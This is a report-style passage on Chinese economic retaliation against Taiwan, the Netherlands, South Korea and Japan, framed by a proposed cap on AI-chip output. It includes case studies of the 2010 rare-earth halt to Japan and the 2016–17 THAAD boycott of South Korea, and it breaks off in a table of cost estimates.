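# Chinese economic retaliation against states that joined chip restrictions

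## Chip output caps and the means China has to punish a state

China has several times responded to another government's policy by withholding goods the other country needed or by closing the Chinese market to its firms. This is usually called economic coercion, which means harming or threatening to harm another state's trade or investment in order to change its policy or punish a past action. Earlier disputes were over territory and missile defence, but many since 2022 have been over semiconductors, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan limited sales of chipmaking machines to China, and China restricted exports of materials that foreign manufacturers depend on.

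One proposal in AI governance is an output cap, an agreed upper limit on how many AI accelerators the world's chip factories may make in a given period. AI accelerators are the chips, such as Nvidia's data-centre processors, on which companies train and run AI models. No government has adopted a cap. To work, it would need the consent of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, called the "producer states" here without implying anything about Taiwan's legal status. All four trade heavily with China. China's treatment of governments that joined narrower chip restrictions is the closest evidence of what it might do to governments that joined a cap.

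### What an output cap would limit

An export control governs who may receive a good but does not limit how much of it is produced. China's own Export Control Law, in China Justice Observer's English version (*Export Control Law of China (2020)*, 2020), defines export control as a state's bans or restrictions on transferring controlled items out of the country or to foreigners. When the United States bars the sale of an accelerator to Chinese buyers, the factory can make as many as before and the seller can look for customers elsewhere.

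An output cap limits how many chips are made. If factories could make ten million accelerators a year and the cap were six million, four million fewer would be available worldwide. Someone would still have to divide up the six million, and if China got few of them, the cap would also act as an export control.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligent AI as a grave threat to human survival, has published several plans that concern chip production. One of them, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban AI training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. These rules limit how chips are used. The number of chips matters only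 because the coalition would have to track every new chip, so that none escapes monitoring, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

MIRI's notes to a related draft treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, add that governments could ban the making of new AI chips altogether if they could not monitor production and prevent smuggling. MIRI concedes that a ban would also prevent harmless uses of those chips. Inspectors would still have to check that factories had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

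A production ban is an output cap set at zero. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) briefly mentions a cap above zero. It lists inspections of chip factories among the tools for a halt and gives "only producing a maximum number of chips" as one rule that inspectors could verify. It rates the technology for such inspections as of medium readiness, meaning that real use would take significant effort. It finds no technological hurdle to verifying a factory shutdown, because satellite images and electricity monitoring would reveal a plant at work. By these ratings, a cap is harder to police than a ban, since inspectors have to count what a running factory makes. According to the notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices distinguish today's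 AI chips from phone chips, so inspectors would know which chips to count.

Both MIRI drafts would deny countries outside the agreement AI chips and the means to make them. The draft by Scher and colleagues also assumes that China helps lead the agreement. In that case, China would be unlikely to punish a chip-producing state for joining and might punish one for refusing, since economic sanctions are among the proposed ways to bring in reluctant states. A cap that Washington and its allies arranged without China would be much more like the chip controls that China has already retaliated against.

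The four producer states matter because each hosts a step in chip production that nobody else can quickly take over. Taiwan has TSMC, the contract manufacturer that makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips for AI, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most AI chips come from a generation of manufacturing technology that probably only two or three plants support. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. South Korea has SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator. The third supplier is the American firm Micron. Japan is strong in photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography), silicon wafers, and many of the machines that coat, clean and cut those wafers. If one of the four stayed out,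 its firms could keep supplying anyone who wanted to exceed the cap.

### Supply denial and market denial

China can punish such a state through supply denial or market denial. Supply denial means withholding goods the target needs, such as gallium or rare earths, a group of seventeen metals that are used in magnets, coatings and polishing powders and that China refines for most of the world. Market denial means keeping Chinese buyers from the target's goods, firms or tourist trade. *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (Kumar, 2026), a survey from the Indian think tank Takshashila, similarly separates limits on what enters the Chinese market from limits on what leaves China. It also includes data rules and countermeasures against foreign sanctions as separate classes.

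When China withholds a material, the harm has little to do with the value of the lost trade. A chipmaker may spend very little on a polishing powder, yet its production line stops without it. The harm from such supply denial depends on how large the firm's stocks are and whether anyone outside China refines the same material. Market denial, in which China shuts out a target's exports, hurts in proportion to what the target sells there, though an exporter can often recover part of the loss by selling elsewhere at a lower price. Both measures also hurt China, because its refiners lose customers when it withholds materials, and its consumers and factories lose a supplier when it blocks imports. Chinese electronics firms, for instance, need foreign memory chips, so shutting those chips out would hurt them too.

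Kumar argues that China mostly limits exports to hurt a country until its government changes course, and seldom to cut it off for good. A permanent cut would damage Chinese exporters and give rival producers time to emerge. But Kumar also sees China increasingly trying to prevent those rivals from emerging at all, for example by banning the export of know-how for separating rare earths and making magnets.

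China imposes some measures through a published order with a number and a legal basis, and others informally. In informal cases, customs officers start to inspect every crate, travel agencies drop a destination, or a licence application gets no reply. The target has nothing to appeal against, and Beijing can deny that any measure exists. Published law can have the same effect if officials don't issue a decision. The State Administration for Market Regulation reviews mergers, even between two foreign firms, when the deal affects competition in China. As Kumar describes, it can suspend its 180-day review clock without limit until the deal's own deadline passes, which leaves the firms with no decision to appeal.

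### What Chinese officials can order

China's formal instruments are mostly recent. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces the present toolkit to 2020 and describes a move from ad hoc countermeasures to a legal framework shared by many agencies. Statutes of the national legislature rank highest, followed by regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and then by the orders and numbered announcements of individual ministries. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issues most of the measures that foreign firms encounter.

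The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, is China's basic statute for cutting off supplies. Officials can require an export licence, which is case-by-case permission to ship a controlled good. With the State Council's approval, they can also impose temporary controls on goods outside the regular list, or ban exports of an item to everyone, to one country or to one company. The law mainly binds exporters in China, who risk a fine of 10 to 20 times the value of the illegal trade if they sell to a blacklisted foreign buyer. Foreign buyers must promise not to change the use of the goods or pass them on without permission, and Article 44 extends liability to organisations abroad that break the rules.

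Article 48, the one aimed at governments, permits countermeasures against any country or region that endangers China's security or interests by "abusing export control measures". It fits an output cap poorly, because a limit on production alone is not an export control, but it would fit the bans on sales to outsiders that accompany MIRI's schemes.

The State Council's 2024 regulation on dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, sets out the export licensing procedure. Under the English text in CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide on an application. Days that officials spend on expert opinions or site visits do not count, and the limit does not apply if the case needs the State Council's approval. A single licence covers one shipment to one user. A general licence covers repeated shipments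 for up to three years, but only exporters with a working compliance system and fairly stable customers qualify. Temporary controls last up to two years at a time, and MOFCOM can extend them twice, for a maximum of six years.

The same regulation lets MOFCOM restrict individual foreign buyers. MOFCOM can put a buyer on a watchlist if it does not cooperate with checks on how it uses the goods, and its Chinese suppliers then lose both the general licence and the 45-day limit. A buyer that officials regard as a possible danger to national security can go on the export control list, after which exporters need special approval to ship it the dual-use items in question. Shipments from the mainland to Taiwan count as exports under these rules, according to the translator's notes. Article 49 also allows MOFCOM to apply the regulation to firms abroad that pass on foreign-made goods containing certain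 Chinese dual-use items or made with certain Chinese technologies. A control on a Chinese material can therefore also cover products that a Korean factory makes with it and ships abroad.

MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) apply to foreign firms, organisations and individuals, but not to states. The two grounds for listing a firm are endangering China's "sovereignty, security or development interests", and breaking off normal dealings with a Chinese partner, or discriminating against one, in a way that violates market principles and causes serious damage. Officials can then bar the firm from trading with China or investing there, keep out its staff, cancel their work permits and impose fines. They may also set a deadline for the firm to correct its conduct, and must delist it if it does so in time and undoes the consequences, which makes the list useful for bargaining.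 A chipmaker that cut deliveries to Chinese customers to stay within its quota could plausibly be listed on the second ground. Morgan Lewis counts 67 listings in 2025, compared with three in 2024.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets China punish the people who make policy. It applies when a foreign state "contains or suppresses China" on various pretexts or takes discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, according to the text quoted in Clifford Chance's *China Introduces Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2021). China Justice Observer's *Anti-foreign Sanctions Law of China (2021)* (2021) says officials may list anyone who took part, even indirectly, in drafting, adopting or carrying out such measures, and may extend the penalties to spouses, close relatives and the senior executives of listed organisations. The penalties include visa refusals, freezes on property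 in China, and a ban on anyone in China doing business with the person or firm. China could therefore list a minister who negotiated a cap or an official who administered it.

The law also forbids anyone to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese parties, and the injured party may sue. Morgan Lewis reports that one such suit, in the Nanjing Maritime Court, settled for 99.7 million yuan. A producer state's chip firms could therefore find themselves unable to obey both their own government and Chinese law. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could lose property in China, where all three run factories.

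Anti-dumping duties are older and look more ordinary. MOFCOM's *Anti-dumping Regulations of the People's Republic of China* (2005) allow a duty if a foreign product is found to be dumped in China, meaning sold there at less than its normal price, and to materially injure a Chinese industry or threaten to. The importer pays the duty as a tax, and the foreign exporter loses the sale. World Trade Organization rules allow such duties, but Kumar argues that China has also used them to settle political battles, and cites the rates on Australian barley (up to 80.5 per cent) and wine (116 to 218 per cent) after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Article 56 of the regulations, the subject of Sarzosa Larrea's thesis *Dumping and state economy* (2013), openly allows China to retaliate in kind against discriminatory anti-dumping measures on Chinese goods, but it does not cover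 a chip cap. A cap would also raise chip prices, whereas dumping involves selling at low ones, so any duty meant to punish a cap would probably fall on an unrelated export.

Legislation since late 2025 has widened these powers. A revised Foreign Trade Law took effect on 1 March 2026. Caixin's *China Revises Foreign Trade Law to Include National Security* (2025) reported that it lets the authorities ban or restrict trade linked to activities that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests. Covington's *China Amends Foreign Trade Law to Expand Countermeasure Toolkit* (2026) says MOFCOM can now bar foreign companies from trade with China on grounds much like those of the Unreliable Entity List, which gives a ministry's order statutory backing.

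The April 2026 regulations on supply-chain security are the closest fit for an output cap. In the translation in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, Article 14 covers foreign countries, regions and international organisations that breach international law and norms by imposing discriminatory restrictions on China, or by carrying out or assisting actions that harm its supply-chain security. The State Council may respond with import and export bans, limits on trade in services or special fees, and Article 16 requires everyone in China to comply. The second ground does not require discrimination, so Beijing could invoke it even against a cap with equal terms for all buyers. It could also invoke it against the international body that ran the cap. How Beijing will apply the rules is uncertain because the ministries had not issued detailed guidance when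 Morgan Lewis wrote about them in April 2026.

### What to ask of each case

These laws leave nearly every threshold to the judgement of officials. A phrase like "development interests" has no fixed boundary, and the statutes say little about when Beijing will choose to act. Past conduct is the better guide, and five questions make one episode comparable with another:

1. What was the trigger, the act of the target state to which China responded?
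2. What did China withhold?
3. For how long?
4. At what cost to the target?
5. Did the target change course?

A published order usually settles the second and third questions. For an informal measure, the evidence is trade statistics and exporters' complaints, and the end is often as hard to date as the beginning. A steep fall in sales to China overstates the cost if firms found other buyers. The last question is the most open to dispute. A government may offer a small concession and keep its policy, or reverse the policy for reasons of its own, and China may lift a measure because it got what it wanted or because its own exporters were suffering. The most reliable test is what happened to the policy that set off the dispute.

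All five questions presuppose that China acted, or at least threatened in public. A threat that succeeds in private leaves no order and no dip in trade, and neither Beijing nor the government that gave way has much reason to disclose it. The visible cases therefore overrepresent governments that were prepared to resist, so a success rate based on them is probably too low. With an output cap, a successful private threat would keep a producer state from joining. Its ministers might cite the cost to industry or doubts about verification, and outsiders could not tell whether Beijing had warned them first.

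## The 2010 halt in rare-earth shipments to Japan

In September 2010 Chinese exporters stopped shipping rare earths to Japan during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea, which Japan controls as the Senkaku and China claims as the Diaoyu. China mined about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths at the time, and Japan bought about half of China's exports. Beijing denied that there was an embargo, and scholars still disagree about whether there was one. The halt is an early case of China withholding an industrial material from one of the producer states, although the dispute did not involve chips. Enough time has passed to see how Japan adapted over more than a decade.

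### From the collision to the resumption

On 7 September a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the islands. Japan arrested the captain, Zhan Qixiong, and extended his detention on 19 September. According to Wang, Cook and Teixeira's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, China broke off ministerial and provincial exchanges, discouraged tourism to Japan, detained four Japanese nationals and kept Japanese companies from bidding for public projects. Rare-earth shipments stopped on 21 September.

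Japanese prosecutors announced on 24 September that they would free Zhan, and he was out of custody by the next day. Chinese customs offices began clearing some shipments a few days later, but on 21 October importers told the Associated Press (2010) that Chinese exports were still at a standstill. Only two of 30 Japanese importers had received a shipment since late September, according to Asian Metal's *China's rare earth blockage taking a toll on businesses* (2010). Chinese suppliers blamed new customs rules, which required paperwork in Chinese and a thorough inspection of every shipment. From 18 to 28 October customs officials also held up shipments to the United States and the European Union, according to a timeline by StratCom COE, a NATO-affiliated research centre.

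Nobody announced the end of the halt, and sources date it up to a month apart. *China's strategy for rare earths and Japan's response* (Taniguchi, 2012) cites reports that China lifted the halt on 28 October. *China: Temporary export restrictions on rare earth minerals to Japan*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures, gives 20 November, and StratCom COE dates the full recovery of shipments to 29 November. The halt therefore lasted between five and ten weeks.

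### Whether there was an embargo

China denied restricting exports within two days. "China has not issued any measures intended to restrict rare earth exports to Japan," a trade official said, according to Reuters' *China denies rare earth ban on Japan* (2010). Premier Wen Jiabao repeated the denial in Europe in early October. The denials are credible only on the narrow point that China published no order, and hardly anyone claims that it did. On 26 September the commerce minister, Chen Deming, suggested on television that Chinese companies might be pausing shipments out of patriotism, which came close to admitting that shipments had stopped. Wang and colleagues also quote a 2012 article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which stated that China had in fact halted the shipments.

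Traders' accounts are the best evidence of what exporters were hearing from officials. An official at a Japanese trading house told Yuasa (2010), in *Traders: China halts rare earth exports to Japan*, that the stop applied only to cargo bound for Japan. Industry executives said in Fuels & Lubes' *China blocks vital exports to Japan* (2010) that Chinese customs had told companies not to ship rare-earth oxides, salts or pure metals to Japan, but still allowed shipments to Hong Kong and Singapore. Another executive told a Japanese newspaper that customs officials had ordered a stop to exports until the 29th. These witnesses were mostly anonymous and had money at stake, but they worked for firms from several countries and agreed on the main facts.

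Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) surveyed 152 firms that autumn, and 66 replied. All 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported obstacles, according to *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi 2018). About 45 per cent said that Chinese customs had stopped their goods in the bonded area, in some cases along with every ship bound for Japan. 35 per cent reported refused licences, and 25 per cent faced new licensing procedures they could not satisfy. Ordinary delays are unlikely to affect all 31 firms. However, firms in trouble had more reason to reply, and the survey counted affected firms rather than missing tonnes. It also could not establish who had given the orders. Japanese officials later told researchers they believed Beijing had issued an order, but nobody has produced one.

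The main alternative explanation is China's annual quota on rare-earth exports to all countries. In July 2010 MOFCOM cut the quota for the rest of the year by 72 per cent, which brought the 2010 total to about 30,000 tonnes, 40 per cent less than in 2009. If exporters had used up their quotas by late September, shipments would have stopped without any order against Japan. Ifri, a French research institute, raised this possibility at the time, and one of Yuasa's trading-house officials expected the quota to run out at the end of the month.

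Zang, in *The production of world rare earth elements and rebuilding of the management*, uses Chinese figures to argue that there was no embargo. China exported 32,200 tonnes from January to September, already more than the full-year quota of 30,258 tonnes. About 16,000 tonnes went to Japan, 2.67 times as much as in the same months of 2009. But these totals mostly cover trade before the halt. Zang also reports exports of 35,075 tonnes for January to November, including 2,090 in November. That leaves about 785 tonnes for October, compared with a monthly average of almost 3,600 up to September. An exhausted quota could explain the fall in October, but not why exports more than doubled in November, when it was still exhausted.

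A quota also does not easily explain the timing or the choice of target. Observers quoted by Wang and colleagues did not expect exporters to run out of quota before late October, and traders said officials had dissuaded even producers with plenty of quota left from exporting. A used-up quota would also have stopped shipments to Hong Kong and Singapore. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the quota may have prolonged the delays in October and November, which would help explain why American and European buyers had trouble too.

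Other sceptics rely on Japanese trade data. *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (East Asia Forum, Australian National University, 2013) questioned the standard account. The political scientist Iain Johnston looked at rare-earth arrivals at Japanese ports and saw no obvious pattern, although an embargo should have reduced arrivals of every kind at every port. These figures are good evidence against a complete cut-off but much weaker evidence against a partial one. The halt began in the last ten days of September, so monthly totals obscure it. The customs categories also put cheap cerium together with scarce metals such as dysprosium, and Japanese buyers were urgently seeking material from other countries.

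Smuggling could also have kept arrivals up. Gholz and Hughes (2019), in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, point out that the trade is so small that one small ship carrying smuggled rare earths could cover a substantial part of Japan's normal demand. Four days before the halt, Chinese customs announced a case in which smugglers had allegedly declared 4,000 tonnes of lanthanum oxide bound for Japan as iron oxide. That equals about a seventh of Japan's recorded imports for all of 2010. A Japanese reporter told Gholz and Hughes that Chinese customs offices had followed the central order unevenly, which would also explain the lack of a pattern across ports.

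The evidence best fits a real but leaky halt that Chinese officials aimed at Japan. How many tonnes they held back is unknown.

### The captain's release and the price of the halt

Zhan was released four days after shipments stopped. Manufacturers often held stocks for three to five months, according to one of Yuasa's trading-house officials, who expected the stop to have little effect on business. Few factories can have run short by then. If the halt influenced the release, it did so because Japan feared the effects of a long one. On 24 September the economy minister, Banri Kaieda, was already warning in the press that the rare-earth problem could seriously obstruct growth. But China was also holding four Japanese citizens and had broken off high-level contacts, and the effects of these measures cannot be separated on the available evidence.

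The importers' reports from late October contradict Gholz and Hughes's claim that China ended the embargo when the captain returned. *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (Seaman 2012) attributes the end of the halt partly to damage to China's own industry, because Chinese manufacturers that used Japanese parts containing rare earths had begun to complain.

China got its captain back without charges, and the Japanese press and public treated the release as a defeat for Prime Minister Naoto Kan. The halt did not weaken Japan's hold on the islands, which Tokyo effectively nationalised in 2012. The nationalisation led to a larger crisis, yet as of October 2012 China had not stopped rare-earth shipments again. Membership of an output cap would be a standing policy, more like Japan's claim to the islands than the release of a prisoner, which a government can carry out in a day.

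The larger economic damage came from higher prices. In December 2010 China announced that its first batch of export quotas for 2011 would be 35 per cent smaller than a year earlier. By July 2011 neodymium, used in magnets, cost Japanese importers about 13 times as much as in January 2010, and dysprosium, which keeps magnets working at high temperatures, about 23 times as much. Taniguchi attributes the surge to fear of shortages, which the halt had spread and the new quotas confirmed. Because the quotas applied to buyers everywhere, not all of the increase was a cost of the halt. By July 2012 neodymium was cheaper than in January 2011, but heavy rare earths such as dysprosium still cost five to nine times their January 2010 price.

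### How Japan adapted

On 1 October 2010, while shipments were still blocked, METI invited companies to apply for about 42 billion yen ($513 million) in subsidies for reducing their use of Chinese rare earths. Vekasi counts 160 qualifying projects at 110 companies. Of these, 65 were for using less of the metals or replacing them, 62 for recycling, 26 for experiments and assessing facilities, and only seven for finding new suppliers, presumably because redesigning a product takes less time than opening a mine.

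Some of these savings came quickly. Seaman reports that some glassmakers replaced cerium oxide in polishing powders with materials such as zirconium, and that magnet makers learned to recover up to 30 per cent of the raw material they needed from their own production waste. In 2012, METI set a target of halving Japan's use of dysprosium within two years. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains*, an economic study of China's 2010 restrictions, finds that they prompted technological changes in foreign industries that use rare earths. It argues that such changes can leave those industries better off than before.

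Stockpiles helped less than their size suggests because firms were reluctant to use them. The Japanese company Santoku had stored a year's supply of magnet grinding waste, which it could recycle at a cost. Its customers asked it to build up two years' supply instead of using what it had. Stockpiling protected individual firms but added to demand when material was scarce. Japan has a public stockpile of rare metals, but Gholz and Hughes could not tell from public documents whether it contained rare earths in 2010 or by 2019.

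Japan relied chiefly on Lynas, an Australian company with a mine at Mount Weld and a refinery in Malaysia, for new supply. The state-backed resources agency JOGMEC and the trading house Sojitz invested $250 million in Lynas in 2011 in return for a steady supply. When rare-earth prices fell again, Lynas came close to bankruptcy. The Japanese investors eased the loan terms in 2016, and a second revision in 2019 secured priority supply until 2038, according to Hui, in *Japan's global rare earths quest holds lessons for the US and Europe*. A purely commercial lender might well have let Lynas fail, and Japan would have lost its main alternative to China.

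Trading houses also bought through third countries. Recorded imports from Vietnam rose from 334 tonnes in 2009 to 1,282 tonnes in 2011, before Vietnam mined significant amounts. Laos also became a source, although it had no working mine. Much of this material probably came from China. Rerouting made it harder for Chinese customs to single out Japanese buyers, but it did not add supply outside China.

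China had neither acknowledged nor documented the halt, as Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China's rare-earth policy* (2010) noted, so Japan could not easily challenge it at the World Trade Organization (WTO). But China's export quotas were public, and in March 2012 Japan, the United States and the European Union jointly challenged them in Japan's first WTO complaint against China. China argued that it was protecting the environment. The WTO rejected this defence in 2014, and China dropped the quotas at the start of 2015.

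By then the quotas no longer restrained much trade. By Zang's figures, China permitted exports of 30,996 tonnes in 2012 but exported only 16,265. In *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly*, Beattie (2015) credits the market as much as the trade rules and adds that Chinese companies evaded the quotas. The lawsuit gave Japan a legal victory more than three years after the halt, over a related policy rather than the halt itself.

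### Did coercion or prices drive firms to diversify?

Quotas, prices and the halt all gave Japanese firms reason to seek suppliers outside China, and all three came within about a year. Vekasi tries to separate their effects using monthly import data for Japan and the United States from 2005 to 2014. American buyers faced similar quotas and prices but were not the target of the September halt. If quotas and prices alone drove diversification, imports should have changed similarly in both countries.

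Vekasi first measures how evenly a country's imports are spread across suppliers. If supplier *i* has share *sᵢ* of imports and there are *N* suppliers, then *H* is the sum of the squared shares, and the index is

1 − (*H* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*).

The supplier diversification index is 0 when one country supplies everything and 1 when all suppliers provide equal amounts. With ten suppliers, for example, it is about 0.21 if China provides 90 per cent and the others split the rest equally, and about 0.69 if China provides 60 per cent. Japan's index rose from around 0.2 before 2010 to around 0.6, while the US index rose and then fell back to around 0.4.

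The statistical method is a vector error correction model, which suits variables that drift over time but tend to move together:

Δ*Yₜ* = *γ* + Σ *Γⱼ*Δ*Yₜ₋ⱼ* + *αβ′Yₜ₋ₖ* + *εₜ*

*Yₜ* contains three values for month *t*: the diversification index, the price of Chinese rare earths relative to the world price, and how much of the quota remained. Δ*Yₜ* is their change since the previous month. The *Γ* terms capture the influence of recent changes. The term *β′Y* measures how far the three values have moved from their long-run relationship, and *α* measures how quickly they return to it. *γ* is a constant and *ε* is random error. Vekasi adds a variable for the halt, equal to 0 before September 2010 and 1 afterwards.

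The coefficient on the halt is 0.144 for Japan (standard error 0.031), which is very unlikely to be chance, and 0.013 for the United States (standard error 0.025), which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither quotas nor prices have a significant effect in Japan once the model includes the halt. The result holds when Vekasi replaces the before-and-after variable with the number of Google searches for rare earths. A separate test shows a break in the Japanese series in November 2010.

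This is good evidence that something specific to Japan changed that autumn, but not that the halt alone caused it. The before-and-after variable also captures METI's subsidies, which were partly a reaction to the halt, and the effects of the March 2011 earthquake on Japanese industry. The comparison with the United States is imperfect because Japan used far more rare earths and its firms had more to lose from the quotas. Officials and companies told Vekasi that they thought the quotas had mattered, and Sumitomo had agreed on a rare-earth venture in Kazakhstan in June 2010, before the halt. The test also cannot show whether China ordered an embargo, since firms would have reacted the same way if they had merely believed there was one.

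### How far dependence fell

A common summary is that Japan cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from 90 per cent to less than 60. The published percentages cover different goods and years:

| Period | What the figure covers | Share from China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | Compounds and metals, by weight | Over 90% | Vekasi |
| 2010 | Compounds and metals shipped directly from China | 82% | Seaman |
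| January–June 2012 | Compounds and metals shipped directly from China | 49% | Seaman |
| Early 2018 | Compounds and metals, by weight | About 60% | Vekasi |
| Around 2020 | Rare earths in UN trade data | 58% | Hui |
| 2024 | Rare-earth metals | 63% | CSIS |
| Early 2026 | Rare earths, approximate | 60–70% | RSIS |

The low figure for 2012 covers an unusual half-year in which Japan imported only 6,100 tonnes, compared with 28,500 in all of 2010, and its buyers had cut their Chinese purchases first. China's share has stayed near 60 per cent since about 2018. Japan had aimed to reduce it to below 50 per cent by 2025, but the estimate by RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, suggests that Japan missed this target.

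Even these shares probably understate the dependence. Vietnam supplies 32 per cent of Japan's rare-earth metal imports, according to *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* (2026) by CSIS, an American think tank. But Vietnam sent all the rare-earth oxides it produced in 2022 to China for processing, and the Japanese-owned refinery in Vietnam may use Chinese raw material. CSIS concludes that it is misguided to claim that Japan has escaped its dependence.

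Japan made the most progress in reducing its dependence on China for light rare earths, which are Lynas's focus. In 2012 Taniguchi found no large source of dysprosium and other heavy rare earths outside China, and RSIS reports that Japan still gets almost all of its heavy rare earths from China. This left Japan exposed when China cut off several of them in 2026 (Reuters, *China cuts Japan off from some materials amid diplomatic spat*, 2026).

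## The 2016–2017 boycott of South Korea over a missile-defence system

Six years after the rare-earth halt, China punished another producer state, South Korea, by closing parts of its market. South Korea had agreed in July 2016 to host an American missile-defence system. Over the next 15 months, Korean pop stars, supermarkets and carmakers lost Chinese customers, and Chinese tour groups stopped visiting. The dispute was not about chips, but South Korea was already selling China more than $20 billion worth a year, and China did not restrict that trade.

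### Why Seoul accepted the system and Beijing opposed it

Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) shoots down short-, medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar that tracks the incoming missile, a fire-control unit, and truck-mounted launchers. The interceptors carry no warhead and destroy the missile by colliding with it.

Seoul had long hesitated to host the system because China, Russia and many South Koreans opposed it. *Chinese Views on South Korea's Deployment of Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD)* (Swaine, 2017) attributes President Park Geun-hye's decision to North Korea's nuclear and missile tests in early 2016 and to worsening relations with Beijing. Park had cultivated China for years, but after the January nuclear test President Xi Jinping refused her phone calls for a month, according to Pak's *Trying to Loosen the Linchpin* (2020). Seoul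 and Washington announced the deployment on 8 July and five days later named Seongju, a county in the south-east, as the site.

China complained most about the radar. *Korea's Recent Trade Performance in Response to External Development* (Bark, 2022) explains that China claimed the radar had a mode with a range of up to 2,000 kilometres, enough to cover the eastern half of China. Chinese experts feared that the United States would use it to weaken China's nuclear deterrent. Seoul and Washington replied that the system was only for defence against North Korea. *China and Northeast Asia* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2019) attributes China's objection less to the radar's practical effect than to fear of encirclement by an American-led network of missile defences. If so, technical assurances about the radar would not have satisfied Beijing, which would have wanted limits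 on South Korea's future role in that network.

South Korean ministers did not expect economic punishment. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Back to Normal?*, the deputy prime minister thought WTO membership would restrain China, and the prime minister thought the two economies depended on each other too much for China to retaliate. Interdependence protected the chip trade but not tourism or retail.

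### From cancelled concerts to the tour ban

The entertainment industry suffered first. From August 2016, Korean celebrities began to disappear from Chinese television and advertisements, and promoters cancelled concerts. The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* concludes that China's broadcasting regulator apparently ordered these restrictions by word of mouth. Booking agents and distributors reportedly heard that they would be fined or lose their licences if they disobeyed. China also stopped approving new Korean films and series, and from March 2017 it stopped approving Korean video games. Because nothing was in writing, cancellations could be explained as promoters' own decisions, and unanswered applications as ordinary delays.

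Lotte, a Korean conglomerate with 112 supermarkets in China, became a target because it owned the golf course in Seongju where the battery was to go. It agreed in November 2016 to give up the land and signed the exchange in late February 2017. Prospect, a British magazine, reported that the company maintained its government had ordered it to offer the site. Chinese authorities began tax investigations and safety inspections soon after the November agreement. By the first week of March 2017 they had closed 23 stores, mostly for alleged fire-safety violations, and by August they had closed 74. Lotte shut another 13 itself, bringing the total to 87. Some stores may well have broken the fire code, so officials could defend individual closures, but the number of closures within days of the land deal is much harder to explain as routine enforcement.

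The tourism restrictions came in two steps. In October 2016 Korean media reported that China's National Tourism Administration had told travel agencies to send 20 per cent fewer travellers to South Korea. The administration denied this, but shares in large Korean hotel chains, duty-free shops and cosmetics companies fell by 7 to 8 per cent. In March 2017 tourism officials reportedly told agencies, again orally, to cancel all group tours after 15 March or risk fines and the loss of their licences. Agencies across the country complied almost at once, which the Asan Forum takes as a sign of central coordination. A handful of state-owned agencies dominated group travel, so officials could gather their representatives and instruct them in person. Stopping independent travellers would have required a much more visible measure, such as a ban on flights or exit visas. More than four million Chinese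 still visited South Korea in 2017.

The evidence of government orders is weaker for the other disruptions. Customs officers returned export documents for spelling the port of Busan as "Pusan" or describing a T-shirt as a blouse, but many exporters admitted to real errors of a kind China had penalised before the dispute. Hyundai and Kia faced a consumer boycott. The state-owned *Global Times* encouraged it by calling on shoppers to teach Seoul a lesson, and Chinese rivals offered discounts to customers who cancelled orders for Korean cars. The two companies' sales in China fell by 47 per cent in the first half of 2017, according to CSDS (2023), a Brussels research centre, and by more than 30 per cent over the whole year. They had already been struggling against cheaper Chinese models, so the boycott does not account for the entire fall.

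Chinese officials consistently denied retaliating. They said THAAD had "triggered strong feelings in the general public in China", according to minutes of a March 2017 WTO meeting cited by the Asan Forum. Korean trade experts urged their government to bring a WTO case. According to Bark, Seoul declined because it could not link the retaliation closely enough to instructions from the Chinese government. The lack of written orders thus protected China from a legal challenge, as it had in 2010.

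### What the boycott cost

Four estimates of the boycott's cost to South Korea circulated in 2017. None is a direct count of losses, and two are forecasts from the first months of the tour ban.

| Date | Body | Figure | How it was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Bank of Korea | 0.2 percentage points off growth in 2017 | Forecast for exports and tourism |
| Spring 2017 | Hyundai Research Institute | 8.5 trillion won ($7.5 billion), 0.5% of GDP | Forecast that assumes 40% fewer Chinese visitors from April to December |
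| Late 2017 | National Assembly Budget Office | 7.5 trillion won ($6.8 billion) in tourism revenue | Fall in visitors from January to September, multiplied by average spending |
| December 2017 | Bank of Korea | $5.2 billion off GDP in 2017 | Expected fall in visitors over the year, multiplied by value added per visitor |

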